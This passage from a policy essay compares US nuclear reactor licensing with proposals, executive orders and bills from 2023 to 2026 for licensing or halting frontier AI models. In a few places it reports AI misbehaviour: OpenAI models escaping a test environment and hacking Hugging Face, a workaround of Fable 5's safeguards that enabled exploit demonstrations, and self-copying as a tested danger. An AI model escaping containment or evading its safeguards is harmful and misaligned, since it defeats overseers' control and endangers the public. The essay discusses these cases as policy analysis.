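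Data from a reactor's operation are better than calculations made before it has run, and Lyman had asked for prototypes. The danger is that the NRC will rely on the Department of Energy's judgment as well as its data. The department inherited the job of promoting nuclear power, so an NRC reviewer who accepts its safety conclusions without checking them partly restores the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974.

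### A narrower role for the outside experts

On November 12, the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. The rule can narrow what the committee studies, but the Act probably still requires some review of every application unless Congress passes the House bill on the subject.

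In its July letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee supported the NRC's main proposal for new reactor rules "at a high level", but warned that the speed and breadth of the changes could produce contradictions. It noticed that draft guidance on worst-case accidents did not cover how to treat a sudden surge of power in a reactor that fails to shut down, which in some very small reactors could do much more harm than a loss of cooling. It also doubted that following rules written for large water-cooled plants would automatically give new designs enough layers of protection.

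The committee would presumably still examine questions this new. The risk is greater with a design that only looks familiar. In June, the NRC cited the committee's involvement as a reason nobody needed to check the staff's finished work, but five months later it reduced that involvement.

### Which rules were ready by November

The order's 18-month deadline passed on November 23, 2026. In December 2025, the NRC had planned to issue most of the largest rules by that date, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports advanced reactors. The 2027 dates below come from the group's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated in September.

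| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory hearings | In force since May 15 |
| Fees | In force since August 17 |
| Energy and War Department reactor data | In force since November 25 |
| Contested hearings | Issued in November, effective 30 days after publication |
| Advisory committee | Announced, not yet in force |
| Plant security | Planned for January 2027 |
| Very small reactors | Planned for January 2027 |
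| Radiation protection | Planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor safety, oversight and siting | Planned for February 2027 |

The NRC has mostly finished changing who checks an application and how quickly, but it has not finished changing the rules on how much danger is acceptable. The radiation rule may matter most to people living near nuclear plants. The NRC (2026) is reconsidering its assumption that even small doses carry some risk of cancer and its requirement to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

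### Correction or erosion

There is a good case that these changes are a democratic correction. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by a large majority because it thought the NRC was too slow, voters elected a president who wanted more reactors, and the president issued his orders publicly. The new procedures apply to every company. Nieh was an NRC inspector and then worked for a nuclear utility before becoming a commissioner. Neither job shows that the industry controls the agency.

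Congress left the words "adequate protection" vague but added safeguards. It separated licensing from promotion, required hearings, required public reports from outside experts, and protected the commissioners from dismissal. *Slaughter* has probably removed the protection from dismissal, and Hanson had lost his seat even before the ruling. The NRC has weakened the hearings and is about to narrow the experts' work, while Congress is still considering bills on both. Each change may be reasonable on its own, but together they leave fewer people outside the president's control who could catch a mistake by the staff.

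The faster hearings and Part 53 look mostly like corrections to licensing, since Congress asked for speed and for rules that suit new designs. Ending the check on finished reviews and narrowing the committee's role look more like a weakening of it, because Congress created those safeguards to test the agency's judgment and has not voted to remove them.

Accident statistics will not show for a long time whether nuclear licensing withstands political and industry pressure. The United States has 94 operating reactors. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of getting through a decade without core damage at any of them is about 91 percent. If the risk doubled, that chance would still be about 83 percent.

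Near misses are more common than accidents, and the NRC estimates how close each serious one came to damaging a core. A rise in these estimates would be an early warning, as would a fall in enforcement without an improvement at the plants. However, Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* reports that the NRC's more serious enforcement actions barely fell, from 73 in 2024 to 71 in 2025. Neither measure is much use for judging new designs until companies have built them.

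The NRC could publish how often its reviews force a design change and how often managers overrule an engineer's safety objection. It could also have the advisory committee fully review a random one in five of the applications it considers routine. If the committee kept finding serious flaws that the staff had missed, Congress would have a strong reason to restore full reviews before many of the plants were running.

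## The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI models

When US senators first discussed licensing frontier AI models, they modeled the idea on the licensing of nuclear reactors and drugs. At a hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the NRC. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and Graham asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said they should.

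### The hearing of May 2023

According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether it can copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a license, but he wanted one for later systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

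Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should require a license. Altman said it would be easiest to set a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to define dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, supported licensing and compared it to drug approval. A developer would have to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it to, say, 100 million people. The agency would monitor the model after release and could recall it.

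Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as those in elections, rather than the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so." But she conceded that some AI tools might need a license, and later told another senator that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

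Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead, and Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade. Hawley's worry about industry control was reasonable. When another senator asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, Altman, whose company it would regulate, offered to send him names.

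### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

That September, Hawley and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published an outline for a law. The text from Blumenthal's office has five clauses and fewer than 500 words.

The licensing clause would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would need programs for managing risks, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules.

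The liability clause would let both the body and victims take action against companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognized harm. Congress would also make clear that AI companies cannot use Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most suits over what their users post. The proposal thus included both the lawsuits Hawley had asked for in May and the kind of agency he distrusted.

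The other three clauses would restrict exports of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, make developers disclose facts about their models' training data and safety, and protect consumers and children. For instance, a person could ask a human to review an AI system's adverse decision about them.

The senators did not include a safety standard. Their conditions concern a company's programs, not its test results. A company could test a model carefully, discover that it helps people make pathogens, and still meet every condition. The text also does not specify whether the body could refuse or revoke a license, or who would appoint and dismiss its leaders.

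The framework was too short an outline to cover everything. Blumenthal hoped to have detailed legislation ready by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, 2023), but Congress never voted on a licensing law based on the framework.

### The developer, the training run or the release

The fullest argument for licensing that year came from 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered requiring a license to release a model widely, much like the approval needed to sell a drug, and possibly another to develop one. Their main reasons for the development license were that thieves can steal a model before its release and that a company may use a powerful model internally or with small groups long before releasing it to the public. To get this license, a developer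 might have to secure its models against theft and assess the risks before starting a training run.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI work, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. Sam Altman had said much the same. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further, giving GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer should need a license.

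Microsoft's blueprint, *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, had proposed licensing the most capable models and the data centers that run them, and having developers notify the government before large training runs. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed the senators' outline in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). The group asked for thresholds that the agency could adjust and a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that detect fraud. In April 2024 it released a draft bill that would require permits to train or release high-risk systems.

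| Design | What needs a license | Threshold | Refusing and revoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | Developing and releasing a model | Preferably capability, though computing power is easier | Models must pass tests, and the agency can revoke |
| Marcus's testimony | Release to a very large public | Mainly the number of users | No release without a safety case, and recall afterwards |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Release, possibly also development | Dangerous capabilities, perhaps with computing power as a stand-in | Depends on meeting safety standards, and the regulator can revoke |
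| Microsoft's blueprint | The most capable models and their data centers | Capability | Depends on meeting safety duties |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The company | Type of model, or high-risk use | Not specified |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Training and release | Computing power and capability | The agency can refuse, revoke and order emergency halts |

Licensing the company is simplest, but a company that handled its last model well may build a far more dangerous one next. Licensing the release gives the agency a finished model to test. By then the developer may have spent a billion dollars on it, and the agency could face pressure to approve it, as Justice Douglas feared with the Michigan reactor. Licensing the training run avoids that pressure, but the agency has to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

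A developer cannot test a model that does not exist, so a rule about who may start training must rely on something known in advance. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26 operations (individual calculations during training) as one possible limit. Such a limit is easy to check, and developers who can afford that much computing can usually afford to comply. But it goes out of date as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which would fall below the limit. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the limit by a formula. The agency would probably do best to use computing power to decide who must notify it, and tests of the finished model to decide whether the developer may release it.

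### Objections to licensing

Licensing could protect the leading companies. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 2 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. Altman told the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few others. A high threshold would spare most startups, but a company about to catch up with the leaders would reach it just as it became a serious rival. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller developers and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their position.

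Senator Ted Cruz makes a broader version of this objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, warning of heavy regulation that only Big Tech "with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists, can navigate". Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls a partnership between government and the big AI companies the "ultimate threat" and argues that robust competition is often the best regulation. Competition pushes companies to fix faults that customers dislike, but it does little to protect people whom a customer wants to hurt, because someone who wants help making a pathogen will choose the model that provides it.

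Licensing is hardest on open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them so that anyone can use, study or alter a copy. If the agency revokes a license, a company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies or reliably report harmful incidents involving them. Altman wanted to leave room for open-source work below the threshold. Above it, the objection that licensing would restrict open release is largely correct, and some supporters intended that restriction. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, told the Senate that developers should not be free to share the most capable models around the world. Under such a restriction, outside researchers lose a way to examine the most powerful models, and users come to depend on a few companies.

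It was also unclear what standards a model would have to meet. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in response to the framework that Congress would first need to define the key elements of AI safety, responsibility and harm. In WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), Anna Lenhart, who used to lead AI ethics work at IBM, said she doubted one body could know enough about fields as different as housing, health care and self-driving cars. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), nobody had yet worked out a detailed approval scheme and assessed whether it would be effective.

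In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell thought that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for AI, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies may contribute to one system. Supporters can answer that Congress never defined "safe" for drugs either and that the FDA worked out its methods over decades, though even in 1938 the agency could at least test whether a drug killed animals.

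Neel Guha and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argued that proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing often do not match the harm that worries people, and that their goals conflict with one another. Strict control of who may hold a model, for instance, improves security but reduces competition and outside scrutiny. This criticism fits the Blumenthal–Hawley framework well, since one body would deal with GPT-4, facial recognition and effects on employment. It applies less to a license that covers only a few severe dangers, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted, although that would leave bias and privacy to other laws.

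Cruz's main objection is that licensing would help China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says Europe has fallen behind the American economy since 1993 because of its "prior approval" regulation of the internet. Many other things affected growth over those decades, so this is weak evidence about licensing a handful of models. The EU's AI Act does not require a license to release a general-purpose model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model offered to people in the country, wherever the developer is based, so that companies would gain little by moving abroad. That would not stop a foreign government from building more powerful models for itself. Marcus's answer was to license mass release and let research continue, which makes sense if the main danger comes from the public's use of a model but would not help if it comes from theft or the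 company's own internal use.

### How the sponsors changed their minds

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate again. By then Donald Trump was president and Cruz chaired the committee. Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

This was a large change, but not quite a reversal. Cruz had asked about a European-style process, and Altman's explanation was mostly about access to training data, chips and infrastructure. When asked next whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had called the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "a strong and positive step" in 2023, but now warned against pre-approval requirements, including those of the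 states.

thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That is plausible, and it makes his 2023 testimony weaker evidence that OpenAI would have accepted a strict licensing law. But the change also counts somewhat against the idea that licensing was mainly a plan to keep out competitors, since OpenAI still had competitors to keep out in 2025.

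Altman has since become friendlier to government review, as long as it is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6. In September he called the administration's voluntary review of a later model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Blumenthal and Hawley still favored compulsory checks, and in 2025 they introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models.

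### What Congress would have left to the agency

Suppose the oversight body's experts estimate that a new model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. They also expect the model to speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year. Under Marcus's FDA-style standard, the body could weigh the lives saved against the deaths and would probably license the model. Under a standard like the NRC's, it would consider only whether the public was safe enough, and might refuse. Senators and witnesses compared AI to both drugs and reactors but did not discuss that the two comparisons can lead to opposite decisions.

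The framework would have let the agency make this choice and decide how much danger to accept and what to do when tests are inconclusive. Congress gave the NRC more guidance than that, since the NRC must at least find that a plant provides adequate protection. Courts probably would not have required Congress to say much more than that the agency may license AI models, must protect public safety and has certain limits on its power.

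The general idea had some public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite one poll in which 52 percent of Americans favored having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later one in which 70 percent did. But support for a regulator does not show how much risk people think it should accept.

The people at risk would have had little say in whether a model was licensed. The framework would give data to researchers and information to consumers, and it would let victims sue, but it does not mention a hearing before the body grants a license. The NRC must offer a hearing to a reactor's neighbors, but offering one to everyone affected would be impossible for a model that could endanger people anywhere. Congress could instead pay a public advocate to argue against each application, or reserve seats on a review panel for people with no stake in the industry. The main value judgments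 would be made in writing the standards. Anderljung and colleagues wanted academics, safety experts and consumer representatives to help with that, but none of the designs gave people abroad a vote.

### An AI agency after Slaughter

The senators called their oversight body independent. If Congress had protected its leaders from dismissal, as it did at the NRC, that protection would very probably have become invalid under *Slaughter* in June 2026, for the same reasons that apply to the NRC's.

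Chief Justice Roberts argued that voters would then know whom to blame. His argument is fairly convincing for a decision about a famous model just before an election. It is less convincing when the risk is a small yearly chance of catastrophe, as it is with reactors.

Control over AI licenses would also give a president influence over what AI models say about politics, a power that control over reactors does not provide. Hundreds of millions of people ask these models questions, including political ones. One of the thresholds Altman suggested in 2023 was the ability to influence people's beliefs. An agency that applied it would judge which models were too persuasive, and its leaders would owe their jobs to the president, whom those models discuss. The First Amendment would limit open censorship, but a company waiting for a license might make its model more flattering to the president without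 being asked. Anderljung and colleagues warned that "narrow political interests" could abuse the power to license, and asked what checks would prevent it.

Now that Congress can expect the president to control an AI agency, it has a strong reason to write a narrower law. It could list the dangerous capabilities itself and leave persuasion off the list. It could also set a numerical limit on risk where tests allow one, require the agency to publish its findings before it grants or refuses a license, and let people outside the industry challenge an approval in court.

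Two of the framework's less noticed provisions, on state attorneys general and victims' lawsuits, matter more since *Slaughter*. The president cannot dismiss state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, or the judges who would hear the lawsuits. Both could act against a company the president favored, but under the framework they would mostly do so after the company's model had hurt someone.

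## Who can stop the release of an AI model without a licensing law

No AI developer in the United States needs a license to release a model, because Congress never enacted the 2023 framework or any law like it. Officials have found other ways to stop a release, and members of Congress have proposed several more. One can compare them by who decides, what standard that person applies, what notice and appeal the developer gets, and whether elected legislators chose to grant the power.

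### Voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

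The developer can decline the review, or release the model regardless of what the government finds. One clause states that nothing in these provisions authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could leave gaps if major developers stay out, or if officials define the covered models too narrowly or allow too little time to find the risks. The public can't judge the threshold because the tests behind it are classified.

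That clause stops officials from treating the order as a licensing power, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The letter that took two models offline

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of its more capable model Mythos 5, when it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Friday, June 12, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

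Officials call this an "is-informed" letter. It tells one company that a particular export needs a license, so the Commerce Department does not have to write a general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the letter's use on AI models unprecedented.

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

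In his letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account. Anthropic's explanation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), was that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The workaround let the model identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and told LBC and other outlets that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

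On June 26, the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after eighteen days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach people who should not have it. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, among other commitments. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to do so (S&P Global, 2026).

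Five Democratic senators objected to the process in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), released on August 4. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but asked what standard it had used, how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated flaw from an unacceptable danger. They also asked for the legal basis of any changes to a model that officials demand informally under threat of export controls. They argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may switch to Chinese models.

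The letter did have a statutory basis. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied on the emerging technologies section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That section lets the secretary impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a license. It also requires the president to set up an interagency process for identifying such technologies, so Kessler's claim that no review was necessary is at least debatable. But Anthropic would have had trouble getting a judge to hear that argument, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review.

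Congress wrote the 2018 law to control what reaches foreigners. If the danger was that anyone could use Fable 5 to break into computers, an American criminal was as much of a problem as a foreign one, but under the letter the American could have kept using the model. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

Officials may not even need a letter. The senators noted that on June 26, OpenAI limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Without a formal order, the company had nothing to appeal, and it is hard to know whether it was persuaded or felt threatened.

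### Bills that require testing

Hawley and Blumenthal replaced their 2023 outline with a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025). It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing program. The ban would cover open-weight releases, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

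This resembles a license, but the bill doesn't require a model to pass any tests, so a developer that cooperates fully could release a model that did badly on every one. But the energy secretary could ask for the model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that failed to hand them over could not release the model. A secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more, and the bill provides no hearing or appeal.

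Congress would keep more control than it usually does. The secretary could propose a different definition of the covered models, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. Congress would then know more when it decided how much danger to accept, but developers could release dangerous models in the meantime.

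Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the NSA would offer guidance but could not block the model or order changes. A model's capabilities would determine whether the bill covers it, and a board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design the tests. If the NSA had not finished its review after 21 days, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

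A developer that refused access would get a warning and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, or about $27 million a day, that minimum is less than half a percent of revenue. The minimum fine under S. 2938 would be nearly 4 percent. A company racing a competitor might decide to pay either fine.

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

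The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies mainly on audits. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the Commerce Department would license inspectors instead of models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed inspector, which would report at least every six months.

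The inspectors would ask whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. By passing the bill, Congress would choose a standard like the FDA's over one like the NRC's, a choice the 2023 framework left open. A model could meet this standard even if it was expected to kill people who had never used it.

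The bill would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts at most 45 days.
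3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review.

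Under this bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, so Anthropic might not have reached a judge under the bill either. But the company would have received the preliminary reasons for the order and a chance to answer them, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

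The bill would also make this the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. But a future secretary could avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as the risk of diversion abroad, which was the reason Lutnick gave for the June controls when he lifted them. Congress would have to close that gap if it wanted to prevent similar controls in the future.

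Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, which would let officials require a developer to fix a problem without suspending the model. The bill would benefit developers more than the people at risk. Members of the public could report dangerous incidents confidentially, but nobody outside the government could demand an emergency order or a hearing on why the secretary had not issued one.

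Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, from opposite parties, introduced a simpler bill in July, days after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Congress would leave the department's cybersecurity agency to decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, and therefore when the shutdown power could be used.

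In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. According to Reuters' account of the terms, relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would also have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Cruz had called prior approval a danger to American competitiveness, so joining these talks was a considerable concession. A power to block is still weaker than a license, because a model can be released if the government does nothing.

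### Congress in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. Also in September, opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. A voluntary accord was signed the same day, but it cannot stop a developer that refuses to join or later withdraws.

By the end of that month the Senate negotiations had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he wanted to move forward and was frustrated by the delay, but that his committee could not act before the election. The House was not going to act before then either. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

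The parties also disagree about state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published on November 19, instead proposes letting states go further than the federal rules. The outline also includes emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but its sponsors have not yet published a bill.

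Any bill that does not pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats won the Senate in November, and Maria Cantwell is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*). She published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). As chair, she could bring a bill to a committee vote, but it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

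### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents, but it doesn't require them to get a license. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond before the Commission imposes a fine and can challenge it in the EU's courts.

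The Commission's power has a clearer democratic basis than Lutnick's, because the elected European Parliament and the member governments approved a law specifically about AI. Voters do not elect the commissioners, though the Parliament can dismiss them as a group. The main weakness is that the Commission may not examine a model until Europeans are already using it.

China intervenes earlier. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the authorities must accept the filing before a public launch, so the filing works much like a license. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and the first group of risks the standard lists is content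 that violates "core socialist values". The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use.

| Power | Who decides | Standard | Notice and appeal | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | US commerce secretary | None given in the letter | Immediate effect, then private talks | Export law of 2018 |
| S. 2938 | US energy secretary | Cooperation with testing | None in the bill | Not enacted |
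| FRONTIER Act emergency order | US commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Usually notice, then a hearing and later a court | Not enacted |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Legal duties and serious risks | Response before a fine, then the courts | Law specific to AI |
| Chinese filing rules | Cyberspace Administration | Security and political content | Review before public launch | Government rules without competitive elections |

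China has the strongest control over releases, but the officials who exercise it are the least subject to democratic control. Prior approval alone therefore doesn't mean that the people at risk have consented. For that, they also need a way to replace whoever sets the standard.

### Companies and courts

A developer can hold back its own model. Before the government intervened, Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The developer usually knows the model best, but it also earns money from releasing it, and people outside the company can't vote on the decision or appeal it.

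Leading AI companies have proposed a shared body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. King & Spalding cite reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. FINRA can discipline brokers effectively because federal law requires nearly all of them to join, and a government commission supervises it and hears appeals. Without a similar statute, an AI developer that disliked a decision could leave the shared body.

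Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Unlike most of the other routes, a lawsuit is open to people outside both government and industry, and the judge has to give reasons. But California generally lets private plaintiffs sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. Even if the nonprofits meet that requirement, a judge would be using a general business law to decide whether the country should accept the risks of frontier AI. That resembles Lutnick's use of the export law, except that a lawsuit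 has a public hearing and the ruling can be appealed.

### Whether speed can replace a statute

The best argument for acting without an AI statute is that officials can respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee. Congress in 2018 did not foresee a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department acted within days of the model's release, while a president who waited for Congress in June 2026 would still be waiting. Officials can also use classified information that they could not reveal at a public hearing.

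Supporters of presidential control could add that Lutnick signed the letter himself, so voters knew whom to blame. But because he gave no reasons, voters could not tell whether he deserved the blame. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not even published the order.

Little evidence suggests that the decision was better informed than one made under a statute would have been. No other agency reviewed it, and the department reversed it in less than three weeks. The department may have known more than it disclosed, and Anthropic's commitments may have made the models safer. But the department published no finding, so outsiders cannot check either possibility or tell whether the next developer whose model has a similar flaw will be treated the same way.

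A statute can also allow a quick response. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act the same day, without warning if necessary, and explain afterwards. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a process would also serve the company's interests, but the senators who criticized the June order asked for much the same thing.

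An emergency power written by Congress would therefore be better than the one Lutnick borrowed, and almost as fast. But the secretary could still do nothing about a dangerous model, and the power would work only if someone noticed the danger in time, which for an open-weight model means before its release.

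## Whether a government agency could judge frontier AI models

A licensing agency would have to find out which models are dangerous without simply trusting the developers. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all created public bodies that can test models, and their record gives some idea of how well an agency could do this.

### Staff and money

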